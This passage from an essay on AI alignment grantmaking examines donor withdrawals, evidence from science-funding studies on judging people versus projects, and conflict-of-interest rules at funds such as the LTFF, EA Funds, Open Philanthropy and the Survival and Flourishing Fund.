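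Moskovitz replied that he had disagreed with the outcomes of too many grants to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default, and that he had no time to get to know every grantee. After trying and failing to deal with the problem grant by grant, he chose "broad strokes" and concentrated on areas where his own conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high. He said his concerns went beyond the bad publicity that many readers thought he feared, because grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence and caused him stress. He also felt personally responsible for what his money supported, and disliked discovering that he had paid to give somebody he loathed a platform.

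This is nearly the reverse of the usual insider advantage. Like other evaluators, Moskovitz lacked the time to check everyone, but he no longer trusted the community as a whole, so he excluded good and bad grantees together. Habryka had asked him for an individual assessment, somewhat as Ellen had wanted Habryka to engage with his arguments. But Habryka had looked at the camp's research leads and teams before refusing it, whereas Moskovitz said openly that he could not examine each grantee.

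The withdrawal also shows that donors can limit how much shelter unusual work gets. Berger confirmed that Good Ventures had made the decision itself, without deferring to Open Philanthropy's view of the costs and benefits, and that he and his staff would face somewhat more constraints. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claimed that the effect went beyond the areas on the list. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so they would propose a project only if it was obviously safe for the donors' reputation. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent a written response.

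Grantees could learn little from Open Philanthropy's own account about what was excluded. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser tried to correct misconceptions about what its AI grantmaking funded. A reader noticed that he had not mentioned Good Ventures and asked whether this meant Good Ventures was closed to policy work by people on the political right. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would now consider "a wider range of recommendations" in that field and was open again to work on digital minds. So there had been some restriction, and earlier applicants in the field could have been turned down for a reason unrelated to their plans or ability.

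Some of the people affected found other donors. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had lost its funding for work on invertebrates and wild animals, said another foundation had agreed to support its insect research through 2026. Its other projects in these areas had no secure funding.

When Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in 2026, its tentative list of funders included Moskovitz, at about $5 million for the first round and $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Tallinn's $10 million depended on others giving the same amount, and Moskovitz's first-round share would cover half of that. Moskovitz had only pledged the money and could withdraw it after seeing the proposed grants, which suits someone who objected to paying for things he had not endorsed. The pledge does not mean he has changed his mind about the areas he left, but he was now willing to consider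 giving money through Habryka's organisation, which he had previously cut off.

### Softened views

If funders penalise disagreement, some researchers will keep quiet. Moskovitz accepted that this could happen after Habryka described how people were reacting to the withdrawal, writing that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He had not intended it and said he would try to reduce it. However, he was relying on Habryka's description of other people's feelings, and Habryka had lost money because of the decision.

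Nobody in that discussion reported softening an opinion to protect a grant. Habryka came closest, but he described giving up a project, Lightspeed Grants, a platform meant to bring in funders besides Tallinn. He said that he stopped building it in large part because Open Philanthropy ended its support for all of his organisation's programmes except LessWrong, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged the work over several years. If that is accurate, a dominant funder slowed an attempt to create alternatives to itself. Moskovitz was sorry to hear it and said he wanted more funders too.

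Another complaint came second-hand from a forum commenter, who had heard from a few people that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign publicly for AI safety policies. Those people thought it feared the effect on the AI company Anthropic. The commenter asked for specific cases. Better evidence comes from donors who hid their support. Linsefors said that some donors had given to the camp anonymously because they did not want their reputations tied to it. They still supported the camp, but their secrecy at least shows that they expected some harm from being associated with it.

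Funders also keep their reasons private. Moskovitz said he would not discuss specific decisions because "additional information is used as additional attack surface area". He had some reason for this, since his replies in the discussion brought him more criticism, and at one point he said it had been a mistake to speak up at all. But applicants who never learn why a funder refused them can't tell whether a particular opinion was the cause. They may drop the opinion needlessly, or keep it and wrongly blame it for the refusal.

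The camp is an unusual case because Habryka published his reasons and the organisers disputed them in public. The organisers also kept their opinions and found another funder. Researchers who changed their stated views to get a grant, or who decided not to apply, would have had no reason to join the argument.

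## What studies of science funding show about judging people and judging projects

Alignment funders publish too little about refused applicants to show whether judging the person works. Larger funders of medical research have fuller records, and some have changed their rules in ways that let researchers compare selection methods. Medicine also has an accepted, if crude, measure of success in citation counts.

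### Long appointments for chosen scientists

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a private American organisation that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on biomedical research. Its investigator programme selects "people, not projects". Universities nominate a few scientists each, and a panel reviews their records and plans. Appointed scientists stay at their universities and may change topic whenever they like. In the early 1990s appointments lasted three, five or seven years, depending on the scientist's rank. A scientist who lost the appointment got two more years of money while looking for other support.

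Most American life scientists depend instead on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research. Its standard grant pays for a specific project for three to five years. Review panels often want a lot of preliminary evidence up front, and the grant is hard to renew if the project fails.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young life scientists. The prizes were small, so the winners still relied mainly on NIH grants. The appointees had better records to begin with, so the economists gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the appointees in publications, NIH funding, sex and type of laboratory. They dropped 49 people who had no close match and compared how the output of the remaining 69 appointees and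 348 prizewinners changed.

The estimated effect of an appointment was 39% more papers, 55% more papers among the most-cited 5%, and 97% more among the most-cited 1%. The two groups had similar output for about three years, and the appointees pulled ahead only after four or five. They also moved into newer topics and used fewer of the subject keywords from their earlier work.

The appointees also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower among that year's papers than anything the scientist had published before. The economists thought this hard to explain if the institute had merely picked rising stars. But by their most comparable estimates, total output also rose by about a quarter, so the proportion of flops rose only slightly. The growth in the very best papers is stronger evidence of bolder research.

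This is the best evidence for funding people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing people. Elite juries had also chosen the prizewinners as individuals, without judging a particular project. The difference was that the institute's appointees then had longer terms, more money, freedom to change direction, detailed feedback and a lenient first review. The institute ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% at the second, and a scientist's recent publications clearly affected the decision only at the second. Per dollar, the appointees published no more than NIH-funded scientists. The economists also could not rule out that the panel had recognised people who were about to branch out anyway.

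Manso had already modelled why the terms of a grant might matter. Researchers will explore if early failure does not end their funding and later success brings a reward. Suppose a familiar method has a 60% chance each year of producing a result worth 1. An untried idea has a 30% chance of being good. It produces nothing in the first year, but if it is good, it produces a result worth 5 in each of the next four. Over five years, the familiar method is worth 3 on average and the untried idea 6. But if the funder renews the grant each year only after a result, anyone who tries the new idea will lose the grant after the first year. A researcher who needs the money will use the familiar method, no matter how the funder chose them.

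### How panels treat unusual plans

Defenders of reputation-based funding also need evidence that project review turns away good but strange ideas. In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but unanimously opposed the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH gave him the grant and strongly recommended that he drop the third project, but he put almost all his effort into it. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

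The panel was wrong about the most important idea in the application, but its grant still paid for that idea, because two conventional projects had won the money and Capecchi had enough freedom to ignore the panel's advice. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not obtained strong data in time, so he was sheltered only for the length of one grant.

Howard Hughes appointees produced more of the most-cited papers than the prizewinners they were compared with, but did worse in project review. Between 2003 and 2008 they applied to the NIH less often than the prizewinners, and their applications received an average score of 178, against 162 for the prizewinners, on a scale from 100 to 500 where lower is better. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign that NIH review discourages exploration, but acknowledged that scientists with other money may put less effort into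 their proposals.

A reviewer's own field may matter too. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes "intellectual distance", the gap between the knowledge in a proposal and the evaluator's own. Panel members usually vary in their distance from a proposal, and they influence one another. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities assessed 97 projects competing for more than $300,000. The experimenters varied whether evaluators saw better or worse scores from other people, and how close those people's fields were to the evaluators' own. Evaluators were more likely to lower a score after seeing worse ones than to raise it after seeing better ones. The closeness of the fields had no measurable effect.

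This makes it harder for a champion to get a plan funded. In the earlier example, an odd plan received scores of 10, 3, 3, 2 and 2. If the champion sees the other scores and drops to 8 while the others keep theirs, the average falls from 4 to 3.6, even further below the bar. Giving each reviewer a separate budget avoids this, provided the plan remains the champion's favourite.

The same effect could occur in a reputation-based fund such as the LTFF, where managers could read a colleague's notes before adding their own scores. If critical opinions spread more easily than favourable ones, a fund that wants to protect unusual work should collect scores before evaluators talk to each other, whether they are scoring a project or a person.

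### Scores for the scientist and scores for the science

In 2014 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a national funding agency, replaced its open grants with two programmes. In the Project programme, ideas and methods counted for 75% of the score, and the expertise, experience and resources of the applicant's team for 25%. In the first stage of the Foundation programme, the applicant's leadership, productivity and contributions counted for 75%, and a one-page summary of the planned research for 25%. Only applicants who passed this stage wrote a full proposal.

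Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) used the change as a natural experiment in *Female grant applicants are equally successful when peer reviewers assess the science*. They analysed 23,918 applications from 7,093 people between 2011 and 2016 and adjusted for age and research field. Men's success rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than women's in the old programmes, a difference that could easily be chance, and also 0.9 points higher in the Project programme. In the Foundation programme it was 4.0 points higher, and the gap arose at the first stage, where reviewers mostly judged the person.

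The *Lancet* published the work in 2019 as *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?* The Hospitalist, a medical trade publication, reported adjusted success rates in the Foundation programme of 12.7% for men and 8.8% for women.

Compared with the old programmes, the Foundation programme cut women's odds of success relative to men's by 30%, but the data are consistent with anything from 4% to 48%. Applicants were not randomly assigned, and Witteman and colleagues had no data on publications. Men publish more on average, so reviewers may have been responding partly to longer records. The finding is more credible because established scientists could apply to the Foundation programme only if an existing grant was due to end between certain dates, which limited how far they could choose their programme. Two of the four researchers chaired an association that had criticised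 the reforms, though one of them held a Foundation grant.

In the next round, women and men succeeded equally often. By then reviewers had been told to take training on unconscious bias, and the agency had decided that a proportional number of women would pass the first stage even if the training did not work. The equal success rates therefore can't show how much the training achieved.

A Swedish study suggests the same pattern on a smaller scale. In 1995 the Swedish Medical Research Council received 114 applications for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. Five reviewers scored each applicant from 0 to 4 on scientific competence, the quality of the proposed methods and the relevance of the research. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, found that women scored lower on all three. The gap was widest for competence, at 0.25 points, compared with 0.17 for methods and 0.13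 for relevance. The council gave fellowships to 16 men and four women.

They then compared applicants with similar publication records. They measured each record in impact points, adding up the average citation rates of the journals in which each of the applicant's papers appeared. A woman needed about 64 more points than a man to get the same competence score, or roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. The average applicant had 40 points.

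Judging people does not always work against women, however. Women made up 37% of the Howard Hughes appointees but only 20% of the prizewinners, and they were more likely to be appointees even after the economists allowed for publications and funding. The institute's small panels closely examined a few people whom universities had already nominated, while reviewers in the Canadian first stage ranked a much larger and more varied group on short accounts of their careers. The studies don't show that this difference explains the results, but it would fit the idea that stereotypes matter more when reviewers know little about the person.

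An author's fame also affects reviewers' judgments, even when they have the complete work in front of them. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002, wrote a paper with Sabiou Inoua, one of his former doctoral students, and they sent it to a finance journal. Researchers studying peer review then invited reviewers, showing some only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, a news report, says Smith had more than 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42.

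*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports that 23% of reviewers who saw Smith's name recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. All three groups judged the same paper, so at most one of these rates can have been right. Scholars were also more willing to review the paper when the invitation named Smith.

The experiment used one paper, one journal and one of the most famous living economists, so we shouldn't expect exactly the same numbers elsewhere. Smith and Inoua also co-authored the study. But the design is good at separating the effect of the name from the quality of the work, which the Canadian and Swedish comparisons can do only by statistical adjustment. The comparison with the anonymous version also shows that the famous name helped and the unknown one hurt.

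### What a tie to a reviewer is worth

The Swedish council recorded whether an applicant had a tie to a committee member and barred that member from scoring the applicant. The other reviewers still gave tied applicants 0.22 points more for competence than untied applicants of the same sex and productivity. This difference was equivalent to 67 impact points, about the same as the advantage of being a man. A woman without a tie needed 131 more impact points than a man with one for the same competence score, and only three of the 114 applicants had that many.

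This estimate is based on only about 14 applicants with ties, and Wennerås and Wold put the plausible range at 29 to 105 impact points. The council refused to release the scores to them until a court ruled in 1995 that the scores were official documents. They reported that reviewers did not leave the committees in large numbers once the scores became public.

Applicants with ties to a reviewer also had better publication records on average, but the bonus went beyond the higher scores those records justified. Knowing applicants better would not by itself explain the bonus, because it would spread out reviewers' estimates of their acquaintances without raising the average. The bonus must come from favouritism or from real merit that publications fail to capture. The reviewers who awarded it were not the ones with the tie, so they could have known of such merit only second-hand.

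Danielle Li, an economist, tried to measure information and bias separately in NIH panels. She treated an applicant as tied to a panel member if that member had cited the applicant's earlier work. Panels have permanent and temporary members, and Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent members. For example, two permanent members might have cited one applicant, and two temporary members another. Applicants matched this way were of similar quality, so if permanent members have more influence, a difference in how the applicants fare reflects the tie rather than the research.

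In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefits of their expertise were at least as large as the harm from their bias, so Li warned that choosing impartial reviewers could lower the quality of what panels fund.

This is the best evidence for the reply that knowing an applicant gives an evaluator useful information, but the ties she studied were citations rather than friendships. A reviewer who has cited an applicant has read their work and may never have met them. In alignment, the nearest equivalent is an applicant whose forum posts the evaluator has read and used. The Swedish ties were closer to what critics of alignment funding have in mind, and the evidence on those ties points to bias.

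Extending the earlier example of acquaintances and strangers quantifies the trade-off. Suppose a fund can support a tenth of its applicants, and an evaluator with many contacts knows half of the applicants. The spread of true quality and the noise in impressions of strangers are the same as before.

| Evaluator | Average quality of funded applicants | Share of grants to the half the contacted evaluator does not know |
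|---|---|---|
| Impartial, knows nobody (noise 300 for all) | 58.8 | 50% |
| Knows half well (noise 25), no favouritism | 63.0 | 19% |
| Knows half well (noise 25), adds 5 points for them | 62.7 | 3% |
| Knows half slightly better (noise 200), adds 5 points for them | 58.8 | 10% |

If the evaluator knows acquaintances well, adding 5 points to their scores barely lowers average quality, which stays much higher than under an impartial evaluator who knows nobody. But strangers' share of the grants falls from 19% to 3%. A funder who looked only at average quality would see no reason to stop the favouritism. The advantage over the impartial evaluator disappears if knowing people improves the evaluator's judgement only slightly, as in the last row.

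Li's conclusion is about the quality of what panels fund, so it could hold even if applicants the reviewers don't know do very badly. She also pointed to harms that appear later. Interviewed by Love in *When the experts are biased*, she asked whether a researcher who expects reviewers to be biased against her field or institution would invest as much in good research or a good application. The American Economic Association quoted her on a student from a minority or a rural institution who decides not to enter a field because it looks "very clubby". Comparisons of applicants leave out people like this student, who never apply.

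### Newcomers in fields with dominant leaders

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied how leaders affect newcomers by looking at what happened to fields after eminent life scientists died early. Early deaths are useful here because they probably have little to do with whether a field was ready for new ideas.

After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field and other scientists published more. In a working-paper version covering 452 deaths, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that articles by non-collaborators increased by 8.6% on average. The additional articles drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many came from scientists who had not worked in the field before.

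This supports the critics more than any study of review scores does, because it suggests that the work outsiders had held back was good. But it is not a study of grants. Azoulay and colleagues attributed the barriers to a combination of ideas, social ties and resources, and found that outsiders mainly entered fields that were less hostile to outside ideas. Outsiders also seemed reluctant to challenge a living leader, so some may have kept away without anybody refusing them money. The leaders need not have done anything wrong, since an outsider may expect the leader to do the work faster.

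Alignment is smaller than most of these fields, and some of its leading researchers also evaluate grants, so a newcomer with a rival approach may need approval from the people whose approach it would replace. The S-process does little to prevent this if all the evaluators regard the same few researchers as leaders.

### Which findings apply to small alignment funds

Defenders of reputation-based funding would most like to cite the Howard Hughes result, but it applies least well to alignment, because most alignment funders that judge the person have not adopted the terms that came with the Howard Hughes appointments.

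| | Howard Hughes appointment | NIH project grant | Typical LTFF stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis for the decision | the scientist's record and plans | the project | the person, if the idea seems plausible |
| Length | 3 to 7 years | 3 to 5 years | 6 to 12 months |
| First renewal | lenient | depends on results | a new decision |
| If the funder does not renew | two more years of money | money stops | money stops |

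A researcher on yearly stipends would need three or four renewals to reach the point where the Howard Hughes appointees began to pull ahead. Alexander Turner got that far with his LTFF grants, but the fund decided on each one separately, so he could not have counted on the next. Evan Hubinger's idea of "a sort of tenure" for proven researchers is closer to the Howard Hughes model, though the fund did not formally promise it to anyone.

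The LTFF could hardly have made such a promise with its unsteady budget, but larger funders could. They could also select grantees by reviewing their projects and still offer long, lenient terms, since the terms of a grant don't have to depend on how the grantee was chosen.

The Howard Hughes appointees were also unlike most people who apply for alignment stipends. They had published about 33 papers each on average, including 17 among the most-cited 5% for their year. Such a record makes it easier to pick people. The juries for the early-career prizes faced a problem closer to the LTFF's, because they chose scientists who were just starting independent work, when their output is hard to tell apart from a supervisor's. The prizewinners' results varied more. The economists excluded 45 of the 393 prizewinners from their comparison as unlikely candidates for the institute, mostly because those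 scientists had not produced a high-impact paper after setting up their own laboratories.

Even those juries could look at papers from applicants' doctorates. An LTFF manager considering a recent graduate might have only a few pages of writing and a reference. With less to read, the manager can be swayed more by a familiar name or an admired referee. In Sweden, a letter of recommendation raised competence scores in only one of three analyses, by 0.10 points, less than half the effect of a tie. References seem to have counted for much more at the LTFF.

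The findings about bias probably carry over better, because they depend on how evaluators react to people, not on the details of a programme. Reviewers in the Canadian and Swedish studies and the finance experiment were professionals judging work in their own disciplines. There is no obvious reason why part-time alignment evaluators, with a few hours for each application, would be less affected by a person's sex, ties or fame. They may have more reason than most to reward fame, since they cannot check a reputation against results.

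Li's finding is harder to apply to alignment research. It depends on reviewers being better informed about work close to their own, which she could test because the quality of medical research can be measured to some extent. Alignment research has no comparable measure, so funders do not know whether their evaluators resemble the third row of the illustration, where knowledge easily outweighs favouritism, or the fourth, where the two cancel out.

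The Canadian results also complicate the remedy that Green-Lowe proposed. The Foundation programme had published criteria and fixed weights, yet it still favoured men when the criteria concerned the applicant's leadership and productivity. Written criteria make scores easier to check once the scores are public, as the Swedish case shows, but they do not remove bias from judgements about people. A fund that scored applicants mainly under headings such as "talent" and "track record" might show the same bias.

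A small fund would also struggle to notice such a gap. Suppose the LTFF received equal numbers of applications from men and women and accepted 30% of men's and 26% of women's. It would need about 4,000 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the difference statistically, which would take four and a half years at its 2022–23 application rate.

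## How conflict-of-interest rules handle grants to friends and colleagues

The Swedish Medical Research Council barred committee members from scoring applicants they had ties to, yet the other members still gave those applicants higher scores than their publications predicted. Alignment funders find even this simple rule hard to apply, because the evaluators best able to judge the work often know the person who did it.

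Funders use three tools to handle conflicts of interest. The first is disclosure, where an evaluator tells colleagues or the public about a tie but may still take part in the decision. This helps only if someone who learns of the tie corrects for it. The second is recusal, where the evaluator withdraws from the decision, which removes their bias but also their knowledge. A fund can also count a conflicted evaluator's vote at less than full weight. This keeps some of the bias and some of the knowledge, and someone has to decide how much weight the vote gets.

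### The LTFF's 2020 draft

At first, the LTFF handled conflicts case by case. A manager with a tie to an applicant noted it beside the application in the fund's spreadsheet, and colleagues decided whether that manager should stop voting. If the manager and the applicant shared a house, the fund usually also sought outside opinions. Any manager could veto any grant.

In *Request for Feedback*, Habryka (2020) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to criticise a draft *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*. He had written it with other fund managers and staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and was not very attached to it. Because he expected a large share of grants to go to people the managers already had dealings with, the draft required recusal in few cases and relied on openness for the rest.

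| Manager's tie to the applicant | What the manager had to do |
|---|---|
| Current partner, or partner until less than a year ago | withdraw |
| Close family | withdraw |
| Partner in a substantial relationship that ended more than a year ago | publish the tie |
| Partner of the manager's partner | publish the tie |
| Housemate | publish the tie |
| Employer or funder of the manager's partner or very close friend | publish the tie |
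| Close friend, seen about four hours a month | disclose the tie |
| Collaborator on a project with $10,000 at stake or 50 hours of work | disclose the tie |
| Candidate for an unrelated job or grant that the manager is also judging | disclose the tie |
| Ordinary friend | nothing |

Managers had to publish a tie only if they remained involved in the decision and the fund made the grant. The draft did not specify who should be told about ties to close friends and collaborators, but Habryka planned to disclose close friendships for a while and let donors say whether any had led to bad grants, which implies that the friendships would be made public.

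The draft also listed looser reasons for a manager to consider disclosure. Some could hurt an applicant, such as an old quarrel, opposing politics or a job at a rival organisation. Others could help, such as a debt of gratitude or a week together on a silent retreat. Managers could decide for themselves whether these mattered.

Another draft policy, from the Centre for Effective Altruism, barred managers from proposing, voting for or arguing for a grant to an employer, a recent employer or a group whose board they sat on. They could still answer colleagues' questions neutrally or argue against the grant. The policy required the same recusal for an organisation that employed a manager's partner. Habryka's draft required only publication in that case, so the two drafts conflicted.

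### Whether close friends should withdraw

One commenter thought the draft was too lax and that managers should withdraw from decisions about close friends and active collaborators, and disclose ordinary friendships. Habryka answered that the managers worked part-time and together had about an hour for each grant. For most grants, only one or two of them knew enough about the project and the people to judge the application, and those managers were usually also the ones with ties to the applicants.

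Habryka expected one of two results if the manager who understood an application withdrew from the decision. The other managers might drop the grant, and he thought the fund would lose its most valuable grants this way, because the people who see why an unusual project matters tend to know whoever is doing it. Or they might approve it because they trusted the recused manager's word, which he thought would make the fund less accountable than letting the conflicted manager vote openly.

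He gave the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre that Open Philanthropy had funded. As he understood it, some Open Philanthropy staff had worked on the projects that grew into the centre, and some later joined it. He doubted that they had recused themselves from the grant decisions, because they knew the most about the grants. A large funder therefore probably accepted such ties, but the example would support his case better if he had also shown that other evaluators would have refused to fund the centre.

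Several commenters thought recusal need not have such large drawbacks. One pointed out that a recused manager could still tell colleagues what they knew, and that the colleagues would then have to investigate more, which Habryka wanted for conflicted grants. Another compared a recused manager to a recused US Supreme Court judge, who takes no part in the debate or the vote. This commenter argued that the policy would achieve nothing if conflicted managers still made the decisions. They thought other managers should research the application themselves, which would also reduce the bias towards people already in the community.

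Habryka's objection is strongest as a point about expertise. The 2019 estimates were ten hours per unfamiliar applicant and $85 an hour, so investigating ten conflicted applications from scratch would have cost $8,500, less than 1% of the April 2019 round. But the fund would still have needed someone with the right expertise and no ties to the applicants.

Another participant defended decisions made despite conflicts of interest more generally, arguing that chief executives often make good decisions about promoting or firing people they have lived or worked closely with. But a chief executive who protects a weak friend is likely to see the company suffer, whereas a manager giving away donors' money for alignment research may never learn that a grant was a mistake.

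Habryka described a compromise the managers already followed. They hesitated to recuse one another, but if a grant's only strong supporters had possible weak ties to the applicant, they collected more references and still counted those supporters' votes. He considered adding a rule to the policy under which colleagues would judge how strong a conflict was and reduce the vote's weight to match, but he worried that the rule would need rewriting whenever the fund changed how it voted.

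### One acquaintance under different rules

In the earlier illustration of acquaintances and strangers, where the funding bar is 60, a fair evaluator funds 13% of acquaintances.

Suppose friendship adds 5 points to the evaluator's impression of an applicant. The evaluator gives impressions of acquaintances a weight of 0.8, so the estimate rises by 4 points and the pass rate almost doubles, to 25%. If the evaluator withdraws and colleagues who don't know the applicant judge the application instead, the rate falls to 2%.

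The table also covers two compromises. With a discounted vote, the fund takes the simple average of the friend's estimate and a colleague's. With outside references, the friend withdraws and the fund relies on two impartial referees who each know the applicant moderately well (a noise variance of 100). The last column is the sum, over all grantees, of true quality minus the bar, scaled so that fair judging scores 100.

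| Who judges the acquaintance | Share who pass | Chance at true quality 70 | Chance at true quality 55 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair evaluator who knows them | 13% | 93% | 7% | 100 |
| A friend with 5 points of bias | 25% | 99% | 31% | 57 |
| Friend and stranger, half weight each | 9% | 80% | 3% | 88 |
| Strangers only, after recusal | 2% | 12% | 2% | 7 |
| Two impartial referees, after recusal | 11% | 76% | 8% | 74 |

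The fair pass rate is 13%, and neither a biased friend nor a panel of strangers produces it. The friend passes many applicants who are below the bar, and the strangers reject nearly all the excellent ones. Publishing the tie does not change the friend's 25% pass rate unless colleagues act on it, and they would need to know the size of the bias to correct it properly. If they took 10 points off an impression that was only 5 points too high, the pass rate would fall to 6%.

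On these numbers, Habryka was right that pure recusal wastes too much. But if friendship adds more than about 7 points to the friend's impression, recusal does better than letting the friend decide. There are no public data on the size of this bias among alignment evaluators, and friends are badly placed to estimate their own.

The discounted vote does better than either extreme here, partly because the stranger's impression is rough but unbiased. The exact weight matters less than including an independent opinion in the average. If a second manager who knew the applicant equally well and had no bias decided in the friend's place, the pass rate would return to 13%, though such a person can be hard to find in a small field. If the fund averaged the two managers' estimates instead, about 17% would pass.

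References work only if the referees are impartial. Four impartial referees would bring the rate back to 13%. But if two of the four referees are friends of the applicant and each rates the applicant 5 points too high, the rate is 21%. A fund that uses references in place of a recused manager should therefore choose at least some of the referees itself. It should also be careful with the recused manager's opinion, because colleagues who simply accept it will fund the same 25% as before.

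### The cost of publishing private ties

Readers of the draft also objected to disclosure. The guideline for a "substantial" past relationship was more than three dates or more than two weeks. One commenter thought the fund should perhaps never disclose such relationships publicly, because doing so could damage reputations, discourage applicants, and make people feel forced to reveal something in order to get or make a grant. Another thought a cautious donor might decide not to give after reading the policy's references to drugs and to partners' partners.

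Habryka defended the detail by saying that, in his experience, more than half of the clearest cases of a conflict of interest leading to an abuse of power came from romantic relationships, which the vaguer policies of the institutions involved had not dealt with. We can't check this because he said most of the cases involved confidential information, but he would have had little reason to write such an awkward list if it weren't true.

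One proposal would have avoided much of the problem by letting applicants ask a particular manager to withdraw. The relationship could then stay private, since the fund did not normally publish recusals. Habryka thought applicants could ask when the fund showed them its draft explanation, and the managers could then vote again without that person. But if that manager strongly supported the application, the applicant would have to give up a favorable vote to protect their privacy.

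Another commenter suggested the Australian Public Service's procedure, in which officials tell a senior manager about any tie that a reasonable person might think relevant. The manager decides what to do and keeps a record in case somebody raises a concern later. Habryka had suggested a small external board for difficult cases, but he feared that extra boards would spread responsibility so widely that nobody felt responsible.

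He also acknowledged that none of this would cover rejections. The fund did not publish them, so it would not publish conflicts of interest on them either, and he was sorry that this left many decisions without accountability. A manager who turned down a rival, or someone they had quarrelled with, would have had to tell colleagues at most. One commenter suggested giving rejected applicants a short explanation that listed any conflicts, and letting them choose whether to share it. This would help applicants the managers don't know more than any rule about friends, because their complaints are usually about being rejected.

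### What EA Funds adopted

EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, later shared a working version of its internal conflict-of-interest policy. Managers were to follow it until a polished version was ready. The working version went much further towards recusal than Habryka's draft.

Close friendships, close working relationships, romantic relationships and shared homes all counted as potential conflicts. A manager with a potential conflict had to tell the fund's chair but did not have to say what kind of relationship it was. By default the manager then left the discussion, did not vote and gave up access to the evaluation document, so that colleagues could write freely. The manager could still offer an opinion, as an outside referee might.

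The policy included an exception that reflected Habryka's worry. If recusal meant that nobody could evaluate an application properly, the fund would first try to pass it to another good grantmaker. If that was difficult, the chair and the executive director would discuss the case. Once they had done so, EA Funds preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict of interest to no evaluation or a much worse one. The policy gave the example of a technical safety researcher who shares a house with the only manager who understands the research area.

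Under this policy, managers no longer had to publish their ties, though they could if they thought it useful. For serious breaches, EA Funds could remove a manager and take back the grant. EA Funds' help page *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation* describes the same approach to recusal at a sister fund, where managers closely associated with a possible recipient must recuse themselves.

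Alex Zhu's 2019 grant to Anand Srinivasan, with whom he had co-founded a software company, illustrates the change. Under Habryka's draft, Zhu would have had to disclose the tie but could still have voted. Under the later policy, he would probably have had to leave the discussion, but the policy would not have required telling readers why, or even that he had left. The later policy probably protected decisions better than the draft would have, but it gave donors less information for checking them.

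### Open Philanthropy's private lists

In September 2016, Open Philanthropy stopped writing in depth about most grants by default, according to its *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant*. Under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped publishing staff members' relationships with grantees from August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that readers needed in order to understand the basic case for a grant. Its reasons were that some disclosures intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees, and that its views had changed on which information was important to share.

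Staff still had to disclose ties internally. According to the conflict policy summary on Open Philanthropy's website in 2025, each grant investigator kept a list of relevant relationships and updated it at least once a year. The list covered family, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, mentees and anyone who supported the investigator financially. The legal team, consulting the organisation's leaders, decided which relationships were material conflicts and what the investigator had to do about each. The investigator might only have to tell the people who approved the grant, or might need an independent reviewer or have to withdraw, depending partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer was available.

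This resembles the Australian procedure and takes the decision away from the person with the conflict of interest. It also allows an independent reviewer to give the kind of unbiased second opinion that helped in the illustration. A fund with five part-time managers and no legal team would struggle to copy this procedure.

Habryka cited Open Philanthropy to defend his reluctance to recuse himself. A commenter replied that Open Philanthropy mainly advised a very small number of donors, who had a lot of influence over it and could presumably see private details, while LTFF donors could see only what the fund published. The commenter compared the two funders to a private company and one listed on a stock exchange, and added that not knowing about Open Philanthropy's conflicts had made its work harder to trust.

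The missing disclosures would have helped outsiders count the grants that went to friends or former colleagues of Open Philanthropy's staff and compare how those grants turned out. Its leaders may be able to do this privately, but its critics and defenders cannot.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 rule and 2025 round

In the 2021 round that Mowshowitz described, Recommenders started by looking through the list of applicants and declaring their conflicts. They voted on these conflicts at their first meeting, and again if a new one came up. A Recommender with a conflict could not fund that applicant and could join the discussion of it only to answer questions.

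Mowshowitz thought the rule mattered less than people might expect, because other Recommenders often made up for the missing support, but he also believed that his own withdrawal had cost Lightcone a good deal. Both can be true, because a group loses little when several Recommenders like it but can lose a lot when the conflicted one is its only supporter. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, was also a Recommender that year, so at least two people on the panel should have been unable to fund it.

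The rule may do more harm now than in 2021, when the panel had, if anything, too much money. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that by the 2025 round there were many more strong applicants, many of which were growing beyond what the Recommenders could support. When money is that short, the remaining Recommenders are less likely to have any to spare for an applicant their colleague favours.

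At least two of the nine named Recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, worked for MIRI, which the round supported. The fund did not explain in its announcement how it handled this tie.

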